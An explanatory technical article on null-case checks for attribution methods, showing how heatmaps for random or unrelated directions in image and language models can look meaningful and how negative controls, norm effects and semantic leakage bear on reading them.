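# Null-case checks for attribution methods: do maps for random or unrelated directions look meaningful?

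## Attribution maps, directions and null cases

An attribution method scores each part of one input to a neural network by how much it contributed to some quantity inside the network. The scores form a heatmap over a photograph or shading over the words of a sentence. People read these attribution maps to find out what a network relies on. A null-case check tests whether the maps are reliable for this purpose by running the same method on something that should carry no meaning, such as a random direction in the network's internal space, and checking whether the resulting map still looks meaningful.

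Attribution maps for random or unrelated directions sometimes look meaningful. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) applied a popular attribution method to VGG-16, a standard image classifier, to find which pixels of one photograph counted towards "King Charles Spaniel" and which towards "Persian cat". The two maps were nearly identical. After both were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their difference had an L1 norm of 0.000371. In a further experiment, they replaced the class signal at the top of the network with vectors of Gaussian noise and propagated these towards the pixels. Unrelated noise vectors became more alike on the way, and for most of the methods in the study their cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). A method that converges like this produces the same map, up to sign and brightness, for "dog", "cat" and noise.

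The dog map may still be right, since its bright pixels may well lie on the dog, but given the noise map it is no longer useful evidence. If the same picture would have appeared whether or not the target had anything to do with dogs, the likelihood ratio is one, and seeing the picture should not raise anyone's confidence that the "dog" score depended on those pixels. This fault is easy to miss in everyday use because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, the usual image datasets show one kind of object per picture, so a method that traces whatever object is there will look right nearly every time.

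### What an attribution method computes

An attribution's target is the number it explains. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), the target is the network's prediction F(x) for an input x with n features. An attribution is a list of n numbers, the i-th of which is the contribution of feature xᵢ. The paper measures contributions against a baseline x′, a neutral input such as an all-black image, because blaming something for an outcome means comparing with a case where it was absent.

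Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many lists of scores fit that definition, because there is one known prediction and there are n unknown scores. Methods differ in the extra conditions they impose. Only a linear model has an obvious answer. If the target is S = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, then feature i contributed wᵢxᵢ.

Gradient times input extends this idea to a deep network. It replaces the weight with the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the target changes as feature i changes, so the score is xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. This score can miss a feature's effect where the network's output has stopped changing. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example S(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input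 gets a score of zero, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the target from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives the input a score of 1, which is the whole change in S. The scores always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

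Layer-wise relevance propagation (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*) instead starts with the target value at the top of the network and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. A neuron k with relevance Rₖ passes Rₖ × zᵢₖ / Σₕ zₕₖ to each neuron i below it, where zᵢₖ is neuron i's activation times the weight on its connection to k. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The near-identical dog and cat maps came from a variant that passes on only the positive contributions.

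*Grad-CAM* (2016) takes the gradient only as far back as the last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse grid of patches with many channels each. It averages the gradient of the target over each channel k to get a weight ωₖ, adds up the channels Aₖ with those weights, and keeps the positive part: ReLU(Σₖ ωₖAₖ). The result is a blurry map of regions. For text, the parts of the input are tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector called its embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual adaptation, which takes the dot product of a token's embedding with the gradient to get one score per token.

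### Directions as targets

Nothing in these recipes requires the target to be a class score. Any single number that the network computes will do, provided that the method can trace it back to the input. So take a layer whose activation for input x is the vector h(x), choose a unit vector v in the same space, and let the target be

S_v(x) = v · h(x)

The vector v is a direction, and S_v(x) measures how far the activation extends along it. A class score is the special case in which the layer is the output layer and v has a 1 in the class's position and zeros everywhere else. The Gaussian noise in the opening example was a random choice of v.

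Attribution without a class output is an established practice. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) treated each component of an image network's embedding as an output and drew maps for it. In language models, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual target, the next-token score, with the activation along directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The paper's motivating example is a harassment report that quotes a toxic remark. The model may continue with a harmless word like "removed", and an explanation of that word will not show how the model represented the toxicity.

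They also tested whether the two targets lead to different explanations, this time by attributing to features inside the model instead of to words. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, disabling the features that appeared only in the toxicity explanation cut the toxicity score from 102.52 to 41.28 and never changed the next token. Disabling the features that appeared only in the next-token explanation changed the token every time and left the score at 101.82. The results for truthfulness were less clear. Disabling the features that appeared only in its explanation changed the token in a quarter of cases, and in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B it barely changed the truthfulness score. The choice of target therefore made a large difference to the explanation, at least for toxicity. Target sensitivity is how much a map changes when the target changes while the input and the model stay fixed.

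A concept vector is a direction v estimated to represent a human concept. There are several ways to estimate one.

- With a linear probe. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect pictures of, say, striped things and a set of random pictures, and train a linear classifier to tell the layer's activations for the two sets apart. The concept vector is the perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Some of their concepts rest on 30 pictures from a search engine.
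- With a difference of means. The average activation over inputs that have the concept, minus the average over inputs that lack it, gives a vector without any training.
- With a text embedding. CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared space, scores an image against a caption by cosine similarity. *From What to How* (2025) writes the score as (x/‖x‖) · (t/‖t‖), with x the image's embedding and t the text's. The rescaled text embedding plays the part of v, so typing a word is enough to produce a direction.

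All of these procedures return a vector for any input. Kim and colleagues warn that a randomly chosen set of images "will still produce a CAV" (concept activation vector). Therefore, neither the label "striped" on a vector nor a good-looking map drawn from it is evidence that the vector captures stripes.

### The null case as a negative control

A negative control is an experimental run in which the effect should be absent. If the instrument still registers an effect, there is a problem with the instrument or the set-up. Attribution methods particularly need such controls because ordinary maps have no known correct answer to be checked against. Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to tell a method's errors from the model's. When a map highlights the background, for example, the method may be faulty, or the network may really use the background. In a null case, the tester at least knows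 beforehand that there is no concept to find.

A negative control needs to be paired with a positive control, a case where the signal is certainly present and the method ought to find it, because a method that returned grey speckle for every target would pass every null check and be useless. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) uses both. For each bird species, it picks one concept that the bird has and one that it lacks (for the indigo bunting, a blue-gray body and a red face), draws both heatmaps for every picture of the species, and compares each heatmap with the outline of the bird.

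There are three things one can spoil to make a null case: the direction, the model's weights or the training labels.

Changing the direction v leaves the input and the network unchanged. The tester can replace v with a null direction, which should carry no information about the concept and is typically drawn at random, or with an off-concept direction, which represents a real concept that the input doesn't show. If the map stays the same, either the method ignores its target or the map's focus comes from the input and the layer and would have appeared for almost any v. Off-concept directions can also reveal a fault in the vectors themselves. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of a horse and a dog for which several methods produce a convincing "sheep" heatmap. The paper explains this as semantic leakage, in which one concept's map inherits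 attribution from another because their vectors are not orthogonal.

One check randomises the network's weights, which destroys what it has learned but keeps the input and the target the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) did this by randomising layers from the top down. If the map stays largely the same, its shape comes from the image and the architecture. Another check trains a new network on shuffled labels. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), maps for this network should not highlight the parts of the input that matter for the original task. If they do, the method is highlighting objects whether or not they have any real link to the labels.

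These checks can't replace one another. Suppose a map colours each patch of an image by the size of its activation, ‖h‖. Randomising the model's weights destroys this map, so it can pass the weight test. But the formula doesn't include the concept direction v, so the map is identical for "dog", "sheep" and a random direction. Testing whether a map relates to a particular concept requires changing the direction.

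### Two matters of vocabulary

Writers sometimes call a null direction "unaligned" with the concept, meaning that the two vectors are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine close to zero. This geometric sense is unrelated to the alignment of an AI system's values. The four concept directions of Palit and colleagues are geometrically unaligned with one another, since after a correction step no pair has a cosine above 0.069 in absolute value.

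This practice has no settled name, so the literature on it is hard to search. Sixt and colleagues compare the map for the correct class with the map for a "random logit", a logit being a class score before its conversion to a probability. Bilgiç and colleagues use "negative prompts" for text that names something absent from the picture. Similar checks appear in work on activation steering, where researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares its steering vectors with five "random controls", which are Gaussian vectors of the same length, while *SteerCheck* (2026) uses the term "null families". Elsewhere the practice may be called random-direction control or negative control.

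### Concentration and semantic focus

A null map can "look meaningful" by being concentrated or by having semantic focus. A map is concentrated when a few parts of the input hold most of the attribution. It has semantic focus when the attribution falls on the parts that express the concept. A map for "dog" that puts 90% of its weight on one patch of sky is highly concentrated but has no semantic focus. If the dog fills most of the frame and the map spreads evenly over it, the map has strong semantic focus but is not very concentrated. A map counts as diffuse only if it spreads over the input and has no semantic focus.

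Concentration can be computed from the attribution scores alone, but measuring semantic focus also requires someone to mark where the concept is in the image. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, for example, measures how much a heatmap's highest-scoring patches overlap with the bird's outline. Even a good outline can leave out parts of the image that the network used. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also gets attribution, and the leaf may well have helped the network recognise the butterfly.

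This distinction determines what counts as failure for a null direction. A few bright patches in odd places on the map for a random v are not a problem. But if the patches keep falling on the dog, a map for "dog" that highlights the same place is weak evidence about "dog". We also shouldn't expect a null map to be blank. Under integrated gradients, the scores must add up to v · h(x) − v · h(x′), which is almost never zero for a random v, so some scores must be nonzero.

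## What the map of a random direction looks like

A null map can't be blank, and for a large family of attribution methods we can work out where its nonzero scores should fall with a little algebra, before running anything. The map of a random direction tends to highlight whatever the model represents strongly. It shows an even scatter of weak scores only under two conditions, and trained networks often meet neither.

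### Deriving the expected null map

The simplest case is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes a variety that averages its N patch tokens into one image vector, h = (t₁ + … + t_N)/N, and passes h to a linear classifier. Patch i therefore contributes tᵢ/N to h. The dot product of each patch's contribution with the classifier's weights for "dog" gives a heatmap for "dog", and replacing those weights with any other vector v gives a heatmap for v.

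Many other methods share this form. Call a method linear in the direction if each part i of the input has a contribution vector mᵢ, which depends on the input and the network but not on v, and if the part's score is

Aᵢ(v) = v · mᵢ

Now draw a unit vector v at random, with every direction in the d-dimensional activation space equally likely. Since v and −v are equally likely, positive and negative scores cancel and the mean score is 0. To get the variance, write the score as a sum over coordinates, Σⱼ vⱼmᵢⱼ, and square it. The squares of v's coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The product of two different coordinates averages 0, because flipping the sign of one of them gives an equally likely v. Only the squared terms survive, and the same argument works for the product of two parts' scores:

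- mean of Aᵢ = 0
- variance of Aᵢ = ‖mᵢ‖²/d
- covariance of Aᵢ and Aₖ = mᵢ · mₖ/d

These formulas follow mathematically from linearity and the symmetry of the draw, so they hold for any network, trained or untrained.

The variance formula implies that a part's typical score is proportional to the length of its contribution. If the patches on a dog have contributions three times as long as those on the grass, a random direction will on average give them scores three times as large in absolute value. The covariance formula implies that the correlation between two parts' scores equals the cosine of the angle between their contributions, so shapes can appear even when all the lengths are equal. Suppose the forty patches on the dog share almost the same contribution vector while the patches around it all differ. The dog's patches then get nearly the same score for any v, so the dog shows up as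 a solid shape against speckle, and replacing v with −v switches it between bright and dark.

A random map is therefore diffuse only if the parts' contributions have similar lengths and are weakly correlated. A random direction has a small component along every concept vector, so it can be thought of as a faint mixture of everything in the layer. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested classifiers that receive an image only as a list of scores along concept vectors. Replacing the learned vectors with the same number of random ones made the classifiers only marginally less accurate, which gives an idea of how much information such mixtures retain.

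Strong features also interfere with ordinary class maps. Gur, Ali and Wolf (2020), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, found that existing methods were good at marking the regions that most influenced the predicted class but poor at marking the support for other classes. They attributed this to salient features biasing the explanation.

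### A worked example with four parts

Suppose an input has four parts and a layer has four dimensions. The parts contribute m₁ = (4,0,0,0), m₂ = (0,1,0,0), m₃ = (0,0,1,0) and m₄ = (0,0,0,1). The concept lies along the second axis, so only part 2 expresses it.

| Direction v | m₁ | Map | Share of absolute attribution on part 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept: (0, 1, 0, 0) | (4,0,0,0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0% |
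| Null: (½, ½, −½, ½) | (4,0,0,0) | (2, ½, −½, ½) | 57% |
| Null: (½, ½, −½, ½) | (1,0,0,0) | (½, ½, −½, ½) | 25% |

The concept's map is exactly right. The null map puts 57% of its absolute attribution on part 1, only because part 1 has a long contribution vector. Shortening that vector to length 1 makes the null map perfectly even. The method responds correctly to its target, and the concentration in the null map comes from the layer.

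There are sixteen directions of the form (±½, ±½, ±½, ±½). The signed map averaged over all of them is zero everywhere, because each part's score is positive for eight directions and negative for the other eight, but the absolute map is (2, ½, ½, ½) for every direction. A tester who averages signed null maps over many draws will therefore get a blank map and may wrongly conclude that random directions highlight nothing. Bertolini and colleagues warn of the same cancellation when averaging maps over the components of an embedding, where the scores −1, 1, 0, 0 have the same mean as four zeros. Averaging absolute values or squares avoids the problem.

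### Which methods are linear in the direction

Gradient times input is linear in v. The target v · h(x) is a sum of the layer's coordinates weighted by the entries of v, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of the coordinates' gradients. Integrated gradients is also linear in v, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on v.

Layer-wise relevance propagation is linear too, because it splits relevance in proportions that depend on the input and the weights but not on v. The same is true of the variant that produced Sixt and colleagues' near-identical dog and cat maps. In that variant, the contribution vectors of all the pixels end up almost parallel, so the correlation between any two pixels is close to 1.

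CLIP is another linear case. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) maps how much each area of an image contributes directly to the image's similarity with a text, and which areas make the image more similar to one text than to another. By linearity, the second kind of map is the map for the difference between the two text vectors.

Grad-CAM is linear until its last step. *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (2024) shows that in simple networks, the weight on each channel reduces to the classifier's own weight divided by a constant. The weighted sum at each position is therefore v · mᵢ, and the ReLU then sets negative scores to zero. In the four-part example, the null map becomes (2, ½, 0, ½), with two thirds of its mass on part 1. Reversing the null direction gives (0, 0, ½, 0), with all of the mass on part 3. The ReLU can thus concentrate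 a map by itself, and two random directions can give maps that don't overlap at all.

After a ReLU, the mean null map is no longer zero. Over the sixteen directions, it is (1, ¼, ¼, ¼). In a wide layer, where the scores are close to normally distributed, the mean for part i is about 0.4 × ‖mᵢ‖/√d. Taking absolute values instead of applying a ReLU doubles this. In both cases, the average null map reflects the length of each part's contribution.

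The derivation fails more seriously when the ReLU or absolute value comes before the sum over channels. LayerCAM, as *MetaCAM* (2023) describes it, weights the activations at each position by the positive gradients there. Grad-CAM++ also builds its weights from positive derivatives, according to *Abs-CAM* (2022), whose own method takes absolute values. These steps discard the signs in v. If the activations are also non-negative, each position's score is a sum of its activations with non-negative weights. Over hundreds of channels, the differences between random sets of weights largely average out, so all random directions give roughly the same map, which shows the total activation at each position.

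This may partly explain a result in *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution for video models. *READ* compared maps for the target class with maps for a randomly drawn class, and for LayerCAM the two had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.77. A method that ignored the class would score 1.00. However, the random classes were real classes, not random directions. The explanation also requires mostly non-negative activations, which a ReLU guarantees but other designs may not.

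### Comparing a concept's score with the null

The null standard deviation provides a unit in which to express a concept's score. For a unit concept vector v at angle θ to the contribution mᵢ, the score is ‖mᵢ‖ cos θ. Dividing by the null standard deviation, ‖mᵢ‖/√d, gives

Aᵢ(v) / sd(Aᵢ) = √d × cos θ

The length of the contribution cancels out of the ratio. With d = 4096 and a cosine of 0.1, the ratio is 64 × 0.1 = 6.4, so the concept's score on this part is more than six times the typical size of a random direction's score. Random directions in 4096 dimensions hardly ever reach a cosine of 0.1, although it would be negligible in two or three dimensions. In the four-part example, the concept's score on part 2 is only twice the null standard deviation, even though the cosine there is 1. Two is the largest possible ratio in four dimensions, where a random direction often lies close to the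 concept. The null direction in the table, for example, has a cosine of ½ with the concept.

Because the length cancels, the ratio doesn't measure how much a part matters. A faint patch in a corner can reach 6.4 while adding almost nothing to the activation, so the raw score has to be reported too. For a fixed cosine, the ratio also rises with the width of the layer. The cosine of 0.1 that gives 6.4 here gives only 1.6 in a layer of 256 dimensions, which doesn't mean that the wider model represents the concept four times as strongly.

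In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) removed directions from the activations of 29 language models. Removing a concept direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, while removing random directions reduced it by 0.07%. The figure for random directions is at the level expected by chance, 1/d, where d is the width of the model. The contrast therefore grows with model width, so Henry does not treat it as an effect size.

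The ratio of 6.4 comes from treating all directions as equally likely. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others. Null directions drawn to match that variation would typically give a larger standard deviation and therefore a smaller ratio.

### What rescaling hides

Heatmaps rarely show raw scores. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual Grad-CAM heatmap as enlarged to the size of the image and normalised for display. If the software divides each map by its own maximum, the maps (0.02, 0.10, 0.02, 0.02) and (2, 10, 2, 2) produce identical pictures.

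Giving each map its own colour scale removes some of the most useful information for a null check. The total score of a random direction, v · h, is typically about ‖h‖/√d, which for d = 4096 is one sixty-fourth of the activation's length. A concept vector with a cosine of 0.5 to the activation has a total 32 times as large. On a shared scale, the null map would be almost black. On separate scales, the brightest patch in each map has full intensity, so a reader can compare only the maps' shapes.

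*CPG-PAD* (2026), a system for detecting attempts to fool biometric checks, standardises each concept's heatmap to zero mean and unit variance, so a concept that barely registers in the image gets as much contrast as the dominant one. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* scales its bird heatmaps patch by patch. It first gives all patch vectors the same length, then divides each patch's concept scores by the largest absolute value among them. Strongly represented patches therefore lose their advantage, which removes one cause of concentrated null maps. However, the scaling also stretches a patch with weak scores for every concept to the same range as a patch with a strong match.

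Rescaling is reasonable when only the shape of the map matters. Bertolini and colleagues rescale when they compare maps for photographs with those for noise images, so that the comparison doesn't just reflect overall magnitude.

Maps can be made comparable while keeping weak ones weak. *ConEx* (2026) divides a concept's map by the maximum activation of the concept's positive centroid, the average of examples known to contain it, so the map stays dim for an image in which the concept barely activates. A random direction has no positive examples, but a tester can show both the concept's map and the null maps on the concept's scale.

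Linear probes also add a trained constant b to v · h. *Probing the Probes* (2025) points out that this constant can dominate the prediction and leave the raw map with the same sign everywhere. Its remedy is to distribute b over the positions, so that the map adds up to v · h + b. A random direction has no trained constant, so if the tester shifts only the concept's map, the two maps will have different zero levels, and some of the contrast between them will come from the shift.

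### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

Whether real null maps are diffuse depends on how much the lengths ‖mᵢ‖ vary, and in many vision transformers they vary widely. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) plotted the lengths of the output tokens of DINOv2, a widely used image model trained without labels, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. In the largest version, most tokens had a length below 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. These outliers were roughly ten times as long as ordinary tokens. The outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training.

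Suppose a model averages its token vectors, and 2 out of 100 are ten times as long as the rest. Under a random direction, each long token will on average get ten times the absolute score of an ordinary one, so the two together account for 20/118, or about 17%, of the expected absolute attribution. After rescaling to the maximum, the map will usually show a couple of bright dots on a dim field.

The dots tend to fall on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, often in uniform background, which is where Darcet and colleagues found the long tokens. A null map of this kind is concentrated, but not on a meaningful part of the image. The same dots can appear in a concept's map, where they are harder to interpret because the long tokens hold information about the whole image. A classifier given a single long token identified aircraft models with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an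 ordinary token. A bright patch of sky in a map for an aircraft may therefore reflect real evidence about the aircraft without showing where the aircraft is.

The pattern differs between models. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* They found long tokens in small models as well as large ones, and OpenCLIP's base model had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP model. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, had none.

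Their plots of token length over the image grid can also be used to predict the null map, because the expected absolute map for a random direction is proportional to token length in a model that averages its tokens. In Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, the long tokens clustered in semantically coherent patches, so random directions should give maps with some semantic focus. In two small models without outliers, DINOv2-S and PVT-b0, the plots preserved structures recognisable from the input image, so random directions should give maps that trace parts of the picture.

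The prediction depends on where in the network the tokens are taken. Both studies measured token lengths before the final layer normalisation, which brings every token to about the same length, apart from learned adjustments. Maps built from normalised tokens should therefore have far fewer bright dots. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers. Many take the features right after a normalisation step, and others could use the unnormalised output of a block. Most don't describe their adaptation in full, so readers can't tell what a null map should look like for those papers.

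Two interventions can test whether long tokens cause the bright dots. Darcet and colleagues trained models with registers, extra input tokens that the network can use as working space and discards at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead edits the activations of the neurons that create the outliers. If the dots in a null map vanish after either change, token length caused them.

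### Tests of random directions on images

Few researchers have published direct tests, in which they draw attribution maps for random directions on individual photographs and score where the maps fall. Sixt and colleagues propagated random vectors towards the pixels, but they measured how similar the results were, not which objects the results fell on.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) found that the images that most strongly activate a random direction in a digit-recognition network look as meaningful as those for a single unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that annotators of text likewise found patterns in 82% of the top-example sets for random directions and 80% of those for single coordinates. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) checked the 2013 claim with maps instead of top images. It is the closest large-scale test, though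 it is about single neurons.

"Network Dissection" compared units with random directions in a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise scenes. Each unit has an activation map over the image. A random rotation of the layer replaced each unit with a random direction v, whose map consisted of the scores v · mᵢ, where mᵢ is the activation vector at position i. For each unit and each random direction, a mask marked the positions where its activation was in its top 0.5% over the whole dataset. The paper compared these masks with human outlines of 1,197 concepts, from colours to objects, and counted a unit or direction as a detector if the overlap between mask and outline, divided by their combined area, exceeded 0.04. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original.

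This is good evidence that random directions don't consistently track one concept across a dataset, though a fifth as many concepts still turned up. It is weaker evidence about single maps. A direction that highlights a lamp in one picture and a bed in the next would fail this test, yet each of its maps would look meaningful on its own. Similarly, in the extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the pictures for one linear combination, chosen as a head detector, looked highly consistent, but it overlapped with the labels over the whole dataset less than the pictures suggested.

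The 80% figure also depends on the architecture. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation on three networks. The number of interpretable units fell in a standard ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet. It stayed the same in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU on its residual outputs, and rose in ConvNeXt, a later design that also lacks an activation function at that point. The last two networks had far fewer interpretable units to begin with. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives single units a special status, and much of the drop under rotation seems to come from losing it. These experiments compare random directions with neurons, so they don't show how random directions compare with estimated concept vectors.

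Bertolini and colleagues come closest to printing a null map, though that wasn't their aim. One of their summaries of the maps for an embedding's d components is the variance of each part's scores across those components. For a method that is linear in the direction, the mean squared score over the d components is exactly ‖mᵢ‖²/d, the variance under a random direction. Their summary equals this value minus the square of the mean score. In their printed maps for deeper layers, the attribution is concentrated on features such as the eyes and nose. Some of these maps use absolute values in intermediate steps, so the match with the formula is approximate, but they suggest that a typical random direction in such a layer would highlight the face.

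Work on models that combine images and text already computes the scores such a test would need. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes the dot product of each image token with a concept vector for a colour or shape. Its controls are colours and shapes absent from the image rather than random directions. It also averages the scores over the sixteen tokens of each object, so no token-by-token map remains.

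## Why an absent concept can still give a focused map

A random direction tends to highlight whatever the model represents strongly. A direction for a real concept that is absent from the picture can also receive attribution from the concepts that are present. Bilgiç and colleagues blame this semantic leakage for the "sheep" heatmap on the photograph of a horse and a dog.

### How one concept's map inherits from another

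Let a_A be the unit text vector for "dog", a_B the one for "sheep", and θ the angle between them. The sheep vector splits into a piece along the dog vector and a remainder u at right angles to it:

a_B = cos θ × a_A + u

If the method is linear in the direction, the map splits in the same way:

V_B = cos θ × V_A + V_u

The first term is the dog's map, scaled down by cos θ. If the picture contains several objects, the map for "sheep" includes a weighted sum of their maps.

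Bilgiç and colleagues computed this factor, the cosine, for all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 class names. The mean was 0.59 and the minimum was 0.097. Even the minimum is larger than the cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions, a common width for CLIP embeddings, which is typically about 0.04 in absolute value. An average absent class would get the map of the class in the picture at 59% of its strength, and software that rescales every map to full brightness would hide the difference.

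The paper's formal definition of a hallucinated explanation is stricter than this. It requires the mean of V_B to be at least as high as the mean of V_A when the image contains only A. If a map's scores add up to the target, their mean is the target divided by the number of parts, so the condition holds only when the model scores "sheep" at least as high as "dog". A sheep heatmap can mislead people without meeting this condition, because the model may correctly give "sheep" a low score while the rescaled map still has the shape of the dog.

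### What the remainder can do

The split holds for any two vectors, so one could equally write the dog map as a dimmed copy of the sheep map plus a remainder. We can't tell from the formula alone whether the dog will be bright in the sheep map, because the remainder can strengthen, cancel or reverse the part copied from the dog map.

Suppose the dog vector is (1, 0) and the sheep vector is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. The table shows three possible contributions from a patch on the dog.

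| Patch's contribution | "Dog" score | Inherited part of "sheep" score | Remainder | "Sheep" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| (4, −3) | 4 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |
| (4, −5) | 4 | 2.4 | −4 | −1.6 |

The inherited part is the same in every row, but the patch supports "sheep" in the first, is neutral in the second and counts against it in the third. CLIP's training encourages results like those in the lower rows, since it rewards a high score for the matching caption and low scores for the others.

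The paper's data suggest that the cosine explains only a small part of the problem. Across prompts for absent classes, the amount of attribution in the heatmap correlated with the cosine for all five methods tested, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.35. Squaring them shows that the cosine accounts for about 3% to 12% of the variation in the amount of attribution.

Much of the cosine may also not be specific to dogs and sheep. If every unit-length class vector consisted of a shared component of length 0.77 plus an individual part, and the individual parts were all perpendicular to the shared component and to each other, every pair of classes would have a cosine of 0.77², or 0.59. "Dog" would then be as close to "stapler" as to "sheep". The real cosines vary, so this model can't be exactly right, but a mean of 0.59 over mostly unrelated classes does suggest a large shared component.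 Another of the paper's examples also suggests this. For a photograph of a giraffe and a zebra, the standard methods produce spurious heatmaps for "bird".

A component shared by all the class vectors adds the same map to every prompt's map. It also adds the same amount to every class score, so the ranking of the classes doesn't change. A model could therefore classify perfectly while all its maps looked alike. One test would be to subtract the average class vector from each class vector and redraw the maps. If the sheep heatmap disappeared, the overlap was general to all class names rather than specific to sheep and dogs.

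### Orthogonal semantic projection

Bilgiç and colleagues propose to remove the overlap before drawing the map. Their method, orthogonal semantic projection, starts with a dictionary of distractors for each class. In the main experiments a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, supplied 40 per class: 15 things that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same photographs, and 10 broader or narrower terms. The method discards distractors too similar to the class itself, since projecting those out would delete the concept. It then proceeds in rounds:

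1. Pick the distractor whose vector overlaps most with what is left of the query.
2. Subtract from the original query its projection onto all the distractors picked so far.
3. After a set number of rounds, rescale the result to unit length and use it as the direction for the map.

The final direction is perpendicular to every distractor picked, so the inherited terms are gone. The paper concludes that if a distractor explains a region, that region's contribution must vanish. This holds only if the contribution lies entirely along the removed vectors. In the example above, projecting out "dog" turns the sheep vector into (0, 1). The dog's patch then scores 0 in the first row, as intended, but −3 in the second, where the uncorrected map was blank, and −5 in the third.

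For the main test, the authors used ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs with outlined objects. They drew one map for the class shown and one for a randomly chosen absent class, applied a brightness threshold, and computed the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which compares the overlap of two regions with their combined area. An absent class has no outline of its own. The paper doesn't specify which outline it uses instead, but it counts lower scores as better for absent classes, which makes sense only if the comparison is with the object that is present.

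| Method and model | Present, before | Absent, before | Present, after | Absent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad, CLIP | 58.66 | 40.88 | 61.33 | 40.74 |
| CheferCAM, CLIP | 48.71 | 44.88 | 51.32 | 42.99 |
| CheferCAM, SigLIP | 37.66 | 36.65 | 39.60 | 38.45 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion 2 | 65.71 | 59.49 | 66.34 | 59.03 |
| Mean of all nine pairs | 48.20 | 40.12 | 51.61 | 40.27 |

LeGrad and CheferCAM build their maps from gradients with respect to the model's attention. DAAM averages attention maps inside an image generator, and SigLIP is a model similar to CLIP. Before correction, CheferCAM on CLIP traced the object almost as well under a wrong name (44.88) as under the right one (48.71). A supplementary table gives 51.90 for the same uncorrected wrong-name case, which would be higher than the right name's score, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

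LeGrad's gap on CLIP was almost 18 points, compared with fewer than 4 for CheferCAM. Both methods used the same model and class names, so the cosines were the same. The difference must come largely from how the methods turn a direction into a map.

A score of 40 for an absent class is also hard to judge because the table has no row for a blank or random map. If the mean covers both object and background, as is common in segmentation, a blank map scores well above zero. For example, when the object fills a third of the picture, a blank map has an IoU of 67 for the background and 0 for the object, so its mIoU is 33.

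The projection increased the average gap between present and absent classes from about 8 points to 11. All of the increase came from better maps for present classes. The average for absent classes rose slightly, with increases in four of the nine pairs, so the projection did not clearly suppress their maps.

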